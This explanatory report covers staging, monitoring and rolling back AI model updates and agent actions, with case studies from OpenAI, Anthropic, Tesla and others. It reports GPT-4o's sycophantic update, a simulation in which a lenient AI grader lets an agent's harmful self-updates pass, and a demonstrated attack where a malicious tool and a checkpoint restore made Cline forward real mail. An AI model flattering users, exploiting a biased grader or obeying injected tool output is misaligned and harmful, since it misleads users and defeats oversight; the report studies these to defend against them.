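Each kind of risk needs its own threshold, because a good average score can hide poor results in one category. For a coding assistant, Chishti and colleagues give the example of passing more than 95% of database tests, producing valid formatting every time, and committing no security violations. They acknowledge that they chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition, and they regard setting them properly as an open problem. One difficulty is that, by the rule of three, a system with no violations in 100 test prompts could still have a violation rate of 3%.

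The plan should also specify who can withdraw the update outside working hours and what happens if the results are unclear. In Lonkar's scheme, an update with unclear results counts as not yet accepted, and the old version stays in use.

### When the grader is too generous

All these thresholds depend on someone judging the outputs, and when there are many outputs, the judge is usually another AI model. Lonkar simulated what happens when the evaluator overrates updates that an agent has written for itself. In each of 3,000 simulated campaigns, an agent proposed ten updates, each with an even chance of being good or harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, a good update raised the true score by 0.25 and a harmful one lowered it by 0.10. To pass, an update had to show an improvement of at least 0.05, after an allowance for chance. One gate used the evaluator's scores without correction. The other subtracted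 the evaluator's error, which was first measured on a separate sample by comparison with a more reliable reference, such as human judges.

| Evaluator's overestimate | Campaigns where the trusting gate accepted a harmful update | Same, with the correcting gate | Good updates the correcting gate accepted, with 5,000 cases per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 76.2% |
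| 0.25 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 | 65.7% |

The jump occurs because a harmful update appears to change nothing and fails when the overestimate is 0.10, but appears to gain 0.15 and passes when it is 0.25. About three in 3,000 campaigns would have no harmful updates by chance, so the trusting gate was probably accepting a harmful update in every campaign that had one. The result was the same even with 80,000 cases. The correcting gate rejected many good updates at 5,000 cases per sample but accepted all of them at 20,000.

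The correction failed when the evaluator was checked on cases that differed from the real ones. Lonkar ran a version in which the evaluator overestimated by 0.05 on the checking sample and by 0.25 on the real one. The gate accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns, even with samples of 100,000.

The simulation contains no real agent, and Lonkar chose the sizes of the effects, so it can't show how often this happens in practice. It does show that a larger sample can't make up for a biased grader. The full correction needs about 67,700 reference judgements for a single measure in one of Lonkar's planning examples. A small team could instead have clinicians regrade a few hundred outputs from each version without knowing which version produced them. That would reveal an overestimate of 0.25 but miss a small one.

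### Security fixes

Staging delays good updates as well as bad ones. Sadeghian and colleagues used 13 data streams to simulate models that go out of date as the world changes. Each retrained model had to pass a two-stage canary test before it replaced the old one. When retraining counted for no more than a single wrong prediction, skipping the test gave better results on 11 of the 13 streams. The score counts all errors equally, so it gives no extra weight to the rare severe harm that staging is partly meant to catch. The results still suggest that keeping the old version isn't always safer.

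The case for speed is strongest when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Suppose they harm 20 users an hour, and a staged release would leave nearly everyone exposed for 48 hours. The delay costs up to 960 harmed users. Suppose also that a hurried fix has a 2% chance of a fault that harms 500 users an hour until a rollback four hours later:

expected harm from hurrying = 0.02 × 500 × 4 = 40 users

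With these invented figures, the fix should go out at once. If nobody is exploiting the flaw and the expected harm is below about 0.8 users an hour, staging is better. The estimate depends heavily on the four-hour figure, because a silent fault might run for days. But a 48-hour trial could easily miss a silent fault too, so this risk is more a reason to keep the fix simple than to wait.

A team can often avoid the choice by splitting the update. It can release a narrow fix that blocks one kind of input or removes one tool immediately, and put the retrained model through every stage. The guardrail platform does this, with a fast route for new attack signatures and a slower one for larger changes. Even an urgent fix can go to 1% of users for 15 minutes first, which is long enough to catch a crash.

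The fix also has to go into the old bundle. Otherwise the comparison group stays exposed to the attack throughout the trial, and rolling back because of an unrelated fault would expose everyone again.

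## Noticing and rolling back a harmful update

Some harmful updates reach all users despite testing, including OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o and six faulty changes that Anthropic made to Claude and Claude Code in 2025 and 2026. Both companies later described how they found and reversed the faults. The delays in doing so had different causes in each case.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

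GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's main model, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

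The model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, a live comparison of two versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none had specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update. Those results were a poor check on this update because the A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, and a model that has learned to please people will score well on those.

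OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that the updated model was too flattering. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

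### Three faults in Claude, August–September 2025

A routing fault began on August 5 and sent a small share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 25, a wrong setting on some servers began to corrupt answers, so that a Thai greeting might appear in the middle of an English reply. At about the same time, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing the next word, which sometimes discarded the most likely one. On August 29, a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the routing fault much worse, and at its peak on August 31 it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

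Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and spot checks and releases changes to a small group first. Its tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic investigated after user complaints increased.

Anthropic rolled back the faulty setting on September 2 and began deploying a routing fix on September 4. It also withdrew the word-choosing code from Haiku 3.5 on September 4. After noticing user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with the same fault, it withdrew the code from that model on September 12. It withdrew the code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers had been unable to reproduce the fault there.

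### Three changes to Claude Code, March–April 2026

The three changes to Claude Code didn't affect developers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface (API). Anthropic could confirm this immediately, so its engineers could concentrate on Claude Code.

Tests of the lower reasoning effort had correctly shown slightly worse answers and much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged which mattered more to its users. The bug that kept clearing the agent's reasoning appeared only in sessions left idle, and tests missed it. The prompt line limiting answer length passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers discovered its effect only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

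| Fault | Began | Ended | How the company reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | About April 29 | Prompt change, then full rollback |
| Claude: wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4–16, later on Amazon's cloud | New routing code |
| Claude: corrupted answers | August 25, 2025 | August 28 or September 2, depending on the model | Rollback |
| Claude: discarded words | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4–12 on the models with reports | Rollback, then a more exact method |
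| Claude Code: lower effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | Old default restored |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | Corrected code |
| Claude Code: length limit | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | Line removed |

OpenAI noticed the fault in its GPT-4o update much sooner than Anthropic noticed the misrouting. The update reached everybody within two days and changed the model in one recognisable way, so users complained about the same thing. The misrouting affected under 1% of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks. A staged release also starts with a small share of users, but the team knows who they are and can compare them with the rest. Anthropic couldn't make that comparison because nobody there knew which requests were going to the wrong servers.

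### Why the diagnosis took so long

Overlapping faults make complaints contradict each other. In late August 2025, one person might have seen stray Thai characters, another broken code, and a third nothing wrong. Overlap also makes the simplest test, withdrawing a change to see whether the complaints stop, unreliable. When Anthropic restored Claude Code's old default on April 7, the bug that cleared the agent's reasoning was still active. An engineer who saw complaints continue could easily have concluded that the newer default had been harmless.

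Noisy tests hide small faults. Suppose, for illustration, that a request sent to the wrong server was 20 percentage points more likely to fail. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average success rate would fall by 0.16 points, which is less than most test suites vary from one run to the next.

Sticky routing made the fault even harder to find, because an engineer who tried to reproduce a complaint would probably reach a healthy server and stay there. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message misrouted, which is much more alarming than 0.8% of requests, so a team should count affected users as well as affected requests.

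Anthropic restricts when its staff can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These privacy rules are good, but they often kept engineers from seeing the exchanges they needed to find the fault. A report button that sends the conversation with the user's consent avoids most of the conflict between privacy and debugging.

Staff may also use a different version of the product from the public. When Anthropic's engineers tried to reproduce the lost reasoning in 2026, an experiment running only on internal servers made this harder. A separate change to how the product displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build.

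OpenAI had taken the same step in October 2025, when users complained that its coding agent, Codex, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company moved all its employees to the public setup and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a product on for some users. The investigators found several small faults but no large one.

OpenAI's investigators also missed a fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, a user outside the company, dates it to a version released on October 1, a month before OpenAI published its findings. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, more than three months after that release. The fault changed the settings that commands inherited when the agent ran them. According to Fitch, it appeared only in release builds and in some users' environments, and it produced no clear error message.

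### Which signals worked

User reports were the most useful signal in all three cases, especially specific ones. Anthropic credits people who sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted examples that others could reproduce. OpenAI improved its feedback command during the Codex investigation so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. The engineers were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day.

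Complaints don't prove that a model has got worse, though. Willison observes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that people who say so often turn out to be wrong. A team therefore needs to know how many complaints it gets in an ordinary week. It also needs to record the product version, model and server with each one, because an increase confined to one server is much easier to interpret than a general increase.

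Side effects can also reveal a fault. The Claude Code bug made the product resend material it would otherwise have stored, and Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. OpenAI looked for links between hardware type and whether users kept using Codex. The links it found gave some support to tests showing that older machines performed slightly worse, and the company retired those machines.

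Automatic checks of the text are less promising. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether measures such as coherence could reveal that a model was losing accuracy during a long conversation. As the model got worse, its replies became more alike and stayed coherent, so an alarm set to detect a drop in quality would not have gone off. None of the measures passed the study's tests of early warning.

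For agents, it may be better to measure how they work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted towards editing without researching first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the faults Anthropic found. The refill clinic could similarly track how often the assistant opens the allergy record before drafting. The clinic could notice a drop from 99% to 80% without knowing the right dose.

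Monitors also raise false alarms. At Microsoft, Chen and colleagues found that 11.0% of the generative-AI incidents raised by monitors were false, compared with 3.8% for other cloud services. Engineers still resolved incidents faster when a monitor had raised them, partly because the alerts often linked to a troubleshooting guide.

### Confirming the signal and freezing other changes

Once a signal looks serious, the team checks whether the product has really got worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving the old and new versions the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. The comparison uses only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Let b be the number that only the old version gets right and c the number that only the new one does. If the update did no harm, each disagreement is equally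 likely to go either way, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

Suppose both versions answer 2,000 questions and disagree on 200, with b = 118 and c = 82. The new version's accuracy is then lower by:

(118 − 82) ÷ 2,000 = 1.8 percentage points

A fair coin gives at least 118 heads in 200 tosses only about 0.7% of the time, so the drop is probably real. If the team had compared only the two overall scores, each near 50%, and treated them as independent, it would have calculated about a 13% chance of seeing such a drop by luck and might have ignored it. With the paired method, Kübler and colleagues could attribute drops as small as 0.3% to real degradation. They also suggest leaving out questions on which the versions are unlikely to disagree, since these add computation but no information. This let them cut one large benchmark by almost half while keeping most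 of the useful questions.

The comparison requires a working copy of the old version and has to run on the systems that serve users. A paired test on two healthy servers would have missed Anthropic's misrouting. The company now plans to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

Meanwhile, the team should stop releasing other changes to code, prompts, settings and experiments, except for urgent security fixes. Anthropic's traffic change of August 29 worsened the routing fault and confused the diagnosis. Graphite, which makes programming tools, reports that Amazon's release system can block new deployments during an incident. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* advises making change records visible to other teams, so that anyone investigating a fault can see what else changed that day.

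### Applying a quick mitigation

A mitigation reduces the harm while the team works on a full repair. The team might change a prompt, disable a feature or divert traffic from faulty servers. OpenAI's new prompt took effect about a day before the rollback finished. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, rightly calls the prompt a temporary fix, because telling a model not to flatter people doesn't remove the habit it learned in training.

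A hurried prompt change can do damage too. One added line made Claude Code worse at programming, so even an emergency prompt needs a short test on ordinary requests.

The team does not need to wait for statistical proof if the mitigation is cheap and easy to reverse. In the refill clinic, requiring a clinician's approval for a few hours costs only some overtime if the alarm turns out to be false.

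### Rolling back or fixing forward

The team then chooses between rolling back and fixing forward, or repairing the fault with a new change. Faulty code caused 21.5% of the serious generative-AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined at Microsoft, but engineers ended only 7.6% of the incidents with a code fix. They ended 15.2% with a rollback and others by changing a setting, adding capacity or improvising. Nearly a fifth cleared up without intervention. These figures describe what engineers chose under pressure and don't establish what works best.

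Time is usually the main consideration. Suppose a rollback takes R hours, while a fix takes F hours and has probability p of working. If the fix fails, the team rolls back afterwards. Trying the fix first ends the harm sooner, on average, only if:

F < p × R

If a rollback takes 24 hours, as OpenAI's did, a fix with a 70% chance of working is the faster choice if it can be ready within about 17 hours. If a rollback takes two hours, the fix must be ready within 84 minutes. The formula assumes that it is immediately clear whether the fix has worked. With a silent fault, finding out might take days, which favours rolling back. A team with enough staff can also start the rollback and work on the fix at the same time.

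To roll back a harmful update, a team needs to know which change to withdraw, but not why it caused the fault. Overlapping changes make the responsible one harder to identify. Anthropic could probably have reduced the misrouting sharply on August 29 by reversing that day's traffic change, but it didn't immediately connect the change with the complaints. If a team suspects several recent changes, it can withdraw all of them and restore them one at a time. It temporarily loses some improvements but doesn't have to guess which change is responsible.

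Fixing forward is the better choice when the old version has a flaw that attackers are using, can't read the current data, or contains the same fault. It also makes sense when the faulty change is old and many later changes depend on it.

### Restoring the bundle and checking the result

A rollback has to restore every part of the release bundle that the update changed, on every machine. In a public notice of August 2025, which Willison quotes, Anthropic said that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours and announced its rollback. The dates of that period match those of the corrupted answers. Sonnet 4 had the same fault until September 2, five days after Opus 4.1 recovered, so a team that rolls back one model should check every other model that received the change.

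An update that misses one machine can cause a disaster, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) shows. In July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers and forgot the eighth. The new software reused a marker on customers' orders that had activated a trading function the firm had abandoned years earlier. The old function was still on the eighth server, and on August 1 the marked orders started it. In 45 minutes it sent millions of unwanted orders, which cost the firm over $460 million. Before the market opened, 97 automatic emails had mentioned the error, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

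Rolling back the other seven servers would have been the wrong response because their old software also contained the abandoned function, and marked orders would have started it. The firm needed to stop the marked orders first. Knight's software used fixed rules, but an AI product can have the same problem if a rollback restores an old component while other parts of the system still send it new instructions.

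After the rollback, every machine should report the hash of the bundle it is running. The team must then use the measures that revealed the fault to check that behaviour in the field has returned to normal. InfoQ reports that one Claude Code user still found the length instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, which a version number wouldn't have revealed.

For the refill assistant, the team could have clinicians read the first 400 drafts after the rollback. If the rejection rate is back to 2%, they would reject about 8. If it is still 5%, there is only about a 10% chance that they would reject 14 or fewer. If complaints continue despite a good result, the team should look for a second fault before deciding that users are mistaken.

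### Telling users

OpenAI hadn't announced the GPT-4o update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. Its first notice about the rollback was short, and Willison criticised it as "relatively thin". Three days after the rollback ended, OpenAI published a longer account in which it promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

When a company stays silent about a harmful update, users can doubt their own judgement. According to InfoQ, some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's early response, which implied that nothing was wrong. Others objected that the company could change the system prompt without telling anyone. Anthropic later reset all subscribers' usage limits, which partly compensated those whose allowance the bug had used up.

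A useful notice gives the dates of the fault, the features affected and anything users should now check. Someone who made a decision based on advice from a flattering model needs the dates to know which conversations to reconsider. A company whose software calls the model automatically needs them even more, because there may have been nobody reading the answers. The team can send the first notice before it knows the cause, as long as it says that the cause is still unknown.

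### What makes a rollback fail or do harm

Pokkunuri, an engineer at AWS, writes in the company's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* that changes in how programs store or exchange data are the most common reason a rollback is impossible. Some of these changes are tiny. Suppose two servers send each other a signal every five seconds to confirm that they are running, and an update lengthens the interval to ten. Servers still on the old version will treat the updated ones as failed and close the connection.

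Amazon's remedy is to split such a change into two releases. For the refill assistant, the first release would let every server read doses in the new format while still writing the old one. A few days later, once the team is confident that it won't need to undo the first release, the second would start writing the new format. The team can safely undo the second release because the version before it can already read both formats. It can't then undo the first as well. This takes longer than having one release write both formats, but it avoids storing two copies of each dose that might not match.

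A rollback may also remove a security fix. The Codex fault that Fitch found came from a change meant to protect the program against tampering. Rolling it back would have fixed the fault but also removed the protection. The team should instead correct or disable the harmful part and keep the rest. If it can't separate the two, it has to weigh the harm from the fault against the risk of an attack.

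In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers corrected what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which then started to affect users. Rolling back the update helped because it also restored the workaround.

A rollback can cause problems when a team restores only part of the bundle. If a new prompt contains a line that corrects a model's recurring error, restoring the old prompt brings the error back. If a team restores an old model but keeps a prompt written for the new one, nobody may have tested the combination. Each workaround should have a note that explains its purpose and a test that fails if someone removes it too early.

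Too little spare capacity makes a rollback slow. AWS notes that keeping both versions running, on two complete sets of machines, makes a rollback almost instant but doubles the cost. A team that has reassigned the old machines may not be able to roll back at all. Suppose a product gets 8,000 requests a second and has 100 machines, each of which can handle 100 requests a second with the new version but only 60 with the old one. The old version can then serve only 6,000 requests a second, or 75% of the traffic. The team could move the riskiest uses to the old version first and limit or queue the rest.

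Users may also have grown attached to the new version. In *The User Adaptation Trap*, Pan (2026) argues that a rollback can disrupt people a second time, after they have adapted their prompts and habits to the update. Pan suggests looking at complaints, because users who object more to the product's tone than to wrong answers will probably take longer to adjust. Pan makes this argument in a personal blog without measuring the effect, but it fits with OpenAI's test users having liked the sycophantic model. The risk of a second disruption is also a reason to withdraw a bad update early, before people have adapted to it much.

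If users are attached to the version being rolled back, the company has reason to give them notice and help them with the change. Where the update did no serious harm, the company can also let them keep it for a few weeks. That would be a poor solution for an update that made the product flatter users, because those who most want to keep it may be those it harms most.

### Tesla's withdrawn update of October 2021

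Late on Saturday, October 23, 2021, Tesla sent new software over the air to cars in the limited trial of its Full Self-Driving feature. By the next morning, owners were reporting that their cars had warned of collisions, or braked, for no reason. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traces the fault to two chips that could stop communicating when a car woke from a low-power mode. The neural networks that interpret video then ran irregularly and estimated the speed of other vehicles incorrectly.

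Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it. On the others, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored earlier software, or did both. By Sunday evening, engineers had reproduced the fault and written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, with the braking features switched back on. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

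Tesla rolled back the update without waiting for a diagnosis, and worked on a corrected version at the same time. It also had advantages that OpenAI and Anthropic lacked. Braking on an empty road is hard to mistake for normal variation, and the trial included only 11,704 cars, all with known software versions.

The mitigation left cars without automatic emergency braking, which made them less safe in a real emergency. Tesla evidently judged that false braking, which could cause a rear-end crash, was worse. The rollback may not have been smooth, since the Australian motoring site carsales reported that some owners lost the self-driving software entirely after having problems. It also quoted Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, arguing that internal testing can't cover every hardware configuration in all conditions.

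### Copies the company can't recall

A company can roll back a chatbot without its users' help because the model runs on the company's servers. It has much less control over a model whose weights anyone can download. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released an open model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, so nobody can now remove it from the internet.

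The developer of an open model can still publish a corrected version, explain what is wrong with the old one, and ask the sites that host copies to add a warning or take them down. Careful users will switch, but people who want the fault will keep the old version. The developer should therefore do more of the staged rollout before publishing the weights, for example by offering the model through its own servers for a few weeks. But a trial on those servers can't test what happens when people download the weights and retrain the model or remove its safeguards.

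Companies that build on open weights can keep the old weights and roll back whenever they like, and nobody can change the model without their knowledge. But they have to watch for warnings from the developer, because no correction will arrive automatically.

Devices that are switched off or out of contact pose a smaller version of the same problem. Four days after Tesla began sending out its correction, 17 of the 11,704 cars still didn't have it. Tesla told its service centres, in a service bulletin, to inspect the software version on affected cars. A company needs a list of every device and its software version to tell whether a rollback is complete.

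Rolling back an update on some devices requires a visit from a technician. In November 2025, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, issued an emergency directive for certain Airbus A320-family aircraft after a software update introduced a weakness in a flight-control computer. The computer runs conventional software, not a trained model. According to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025), the order affected about 6,000 aircraft and gave airlines until November 30 to comply. On newer aircraft, the fix was essentially to reverse the update, which took at most a few hours and could be done between flights, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. A contributor to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a mailing-list discussion, pointed out that the directive required airlines to replace or modify the computer, although the press had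 described it as an order to reinstall the previous software. EASA later replaced the directive with one that offers other ways to comply.

On a device that runs only one version at a time, a rollback avoids communication errors between old and new servers, but the old version may still be unable to read saved data. A device that is often offline should keep its previous version in storage and return to it if the new one fails a check at start-up. This check can detect a crash, but probably not a slight loss of accuracy. To deal with a loss like that, the maker needs a way to reach the owner, such as a letter, a phone call or a notice at the clinic that supplied the device.

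## Undoing actions an AI agent has already taken

Rolling back an update doesn't undo the orders an AI agent has already sent, the files it has edited or the notes it has stored. Undoing those takes three separate operations:

- Restoring the agent's own state brings back an earlier conversation, plan and list of finished steps.
- Restoring files or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) brings back the material the agent was working on.
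- Offsetting outside effects means taking new actions, such as a refund or a correction, in systems the team doesn't control.

A team that does only one of these can make things worse. Suppose the refill assistant crashes and the clinic restores its conversation from ten minutes earlier. The pharmacy still has any order the assistant sent in those ten minutes, but the restored conversation has no record of it.

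### What checkpoints save and miss

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that save checkpoints for agents and sorted them by what a rollback restores. Three of these systems show the range of what can be restored.

| Product | What a checkpoint saves | When | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, a library for building agents as a series of steps | Messages, intermediate results and the steps still to run | After every step | Files, running programs, outside services |
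| Cline, a coding agent inside a programmer's editor | The project's files and the matching point in the conversation | After file changes and terminal commands | Running programs, installed software, files outside the project, outside services |
| E2B, which provides isolated cloud computers for agents | Files and memory on that computer, including running programs | When the developer's program asks for it | Anything the agent's controlling software keeps elsewhere, outside services |

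When LangGraph resumes from an earlier checkpoint, it runs all the later steps again, including model and tool calls. Cline lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. E2B starts a new cloud computer from the saved one, so several copies can run from the same saved state.

Default limits can also make some changes impossible to undo. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and skips files larger than 10 MB, so its checkpoints can't restore a large database file.

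### Five ways a restored agent can go wrong

A checkpoint can be restored without errors and still mislead the agent, because facts that were true together when the agent recorded them may no longer all be true. Wu and colleagues describe five failure modes.

- **Incomplete internal state.** The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. An agent checks a settings file and notes that it is valid. After a crash the note comes back, but the file returns to its original, unchecked version.
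- **Inconsistent checkpoint.** The restored parts come from different moments. An agent repairs a security hole and tests the repair. The user then restores the files from before the repair and the conversation from after the tests, so the agent submits the faulty file as tested.
- **Outside mismatch.** The world has changed since the checkpoint. A list of people who may receive confidential documents comes back with the name of someone who has left the company.
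- **Divergent replay.** The agent repeats a step and gets a different result. A random sample of tests finds a defect, but after a rollback a new sample misses it and the agent releases the product. Anyone who can trigger rollbacks can keep trying until the result suits them.
- **Unrecorded outside effect.** The rollback erases the agent's record of something it did. An agent creates a new cloud credential, crashes before noting it down, and creates another. The forgotten credential stays active and nobody is keeping track of it.

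An attacker can cause these failures on purpose. In one demonstration, Cline was setting up mail forwarding on a test mailbox and then switched to a real one to inspect it. A malicious tool made that inspection fail, and the user restored the earlier conversation. Cline went back to setting up forwarding for the test mailbox, but the mail service still had the real one selected, so it began forwarding real mail out of the account.

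### How often the failures occur

To measure how common these failures are, Wu and colleagues took 347 tasks from two collections of agent tests, covering command-line work, databases and a simulated household. They ran every task on five frameworks, for a total of 1,735 executions. They then restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and repeated the steps that followed. The table gives the share of executions with each failure. The columns for single products are calculated from the published counts.

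| Failure mode | LangGraph | Cline | E2B | All five frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | 86% | 82% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | 0% | 72% | 0% | 28.2% |
| Outside mismatch | 29% | 0% | 16% | 11.4% |
| Divergent replay | 66% | 79% | 50% | 67.7% |
| Unrecorded outside effect | 5% | 1% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

E2B captures a whole computer at one moment, which avoids incomplete and inconsistent state but takes more storage than saving a conversation. The table isn't a fair ranking because the frameworks save checkpoints at different times.

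The percentages count hazards, meaning differences that could change the outcome of the task, whether or not they did. Many of these would do no harm in practice. However, the researchers turned all 30 of the hazards they picked into working attacks, assuming that the attacker could slip instructions into the agent's task.

The study also used a single model, DeepSeek-V4, and another model might be better or worse at repeating its own steps. The 2.3% figure for unrecorded outside effects is weak evidence about agents that handle payments or send messages, because few of the test tasks involved an outside service.

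### Letting an agent go back and try again

Sometimes the reason for rolling back an agent is to make its replay diverge from the first run. An agent that failed because of a bad plan has to do something different the second time.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint of the agent's conversation and working files each time the model makes a decision. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the conversation and files from that point and adds the note. It takes the steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of running them again, so it doesn't repeat their outside effects. It can't undo network requests or calls to outside services made after the checkpoint.

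The main test used 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a checking program described the first requirement the work had failed. The researchers also switched off parts of the system in turn. These results are for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Setup | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding; the agent carries on from where it is | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
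| Conversation restored, files left as they are | 43.9% |
| Files restored, conversation left as it is | 65.9% |
| Both restored, but no note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Restoring the conversation without the files was much worse than not rewinding at all, because the restored conversation reflected an earlier version of the project than the one the agent was editing. Cline users can create the same mismatch by restoring only the conversation. The note mattered almost as much, because without it the agent was liable to repeat its mistake.

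One task shows how rewinding helps. The agent had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue some files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. Because of a wrong setting, the catalogue program overwrote those six with valid files. An agent that carried on could only create new damaged files, which didn't match the originals. Another approach restarted the task 26 times. This restored the originals but discarded the repairs, and it never met every requirement. AgentRewind went back to just before the catalogue program ran, kept the repairs, and finished the task.

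The researchers also took 50 runs that had got stuck and continued each one twice, once with AgentRewind and once without rewinding. With AgentRewind, 30% recovered, compared with 8% without it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Most products also lack a program that reports which requirement the agent has failed, and an agent that hasn't detected its failure has no reason to rewind.

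### A payment made twice

An agent's outside effects matter most in products that handle money or medicine. For example, Wu and colleagues made a LangGraph agent pay an invoice twice on a single approval.

| Event | Latest checkpoint | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A manager approves a $1,200 invoice | Approved, unpaid | $0 |
| The agent sends the payment and the bank carries it out | Approved, unpaid | $1,200 |
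| The request for a receipt fails, so the agent's step never finishes | Approved, unpaid | $1,200 |
| The software restores the latest checkpoint | Approved, unpaid | $1,200 |
| The agent sees an approved, unpaid invoice and pays it | Approved, unpaid | $2,400 |

Recording the payment as made before sending it can also fail. If the crash comes between the two steps, the restored agent treats the payment as made and the supplier gets nothing. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows made up of payments, messages and changes to online resources, deliberately causing a failure between the action and the record. Acting first failed in 90 workflows, usually because the agent repeated the action, and recording first failed in 93, usually because the agent skipped it. The results show that changing the order can't solve the problem, but not how often real products fail, because every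 failure came at the worst possible moment.

The solution combines an idempotency key with a durable record, meaning a log that no rollback can alter. Ordinary software, not the model, should handle both:

1. Before the payment, the software creates a key for this invoice and writes the key and the complete request to the log.
2. It sends the request to the bank with the key attached.
3. When the bank confirms, the software logs the transaction number and marks the manager's approval as used.
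4. After a rollback, the software checks the log before letting the agent pay anything. If the payment is complete, it gives the agent the recorded result. If the outcome is unknown, it sends the identical request with the same key.

If the bank has already made the payment, it recognises the key and returns the original result. Otherwise, it makes the payment now, so the supplier gets $1,200 in either case.

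The log has to hold the whole request because the agent may reword it when retrying, and some services reject a reused key if the amount or another detail has changed. Each intended payment should also have its own key. A key calculated from the supplier's name and the amount would block the second of two genuine $1,200 invoices from the same supplier.

A log without keys isn't enough to prevent duplicate actions. In *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), two small open models carried out 12 workflows in which the service completed the action but its confirmation was lost. Simple retries duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials. Keeping a local log reduced this only to 51.7%, because the log couldn't show whether the service had acted. Attaching keys reduced it to 45.4%, a small improvement because only three of the 12 services honoured them. Those three produced no duplicates, while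 five services with no protection produced one in every trial.

### Why checking first isn't enough

A careful agent might check whether a payment went through before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works in 25,930 trials with nine recent models and six simulated services. When the service had completed the action but its reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked and duplicated the action in 0.5% of trials, compared with 18% for weaker models.

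Checking whether an action went through before retrying it fails when the original request is still in transit. For example, an agent gets no reply to a payment request, finds no payment in the bank's list, and pays again. Then the original request arrives. In this situation, even the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of trials. When the network itself delivered a request twice, the duplication rate was 74%, and the agent often had no sign that anything was wrong.

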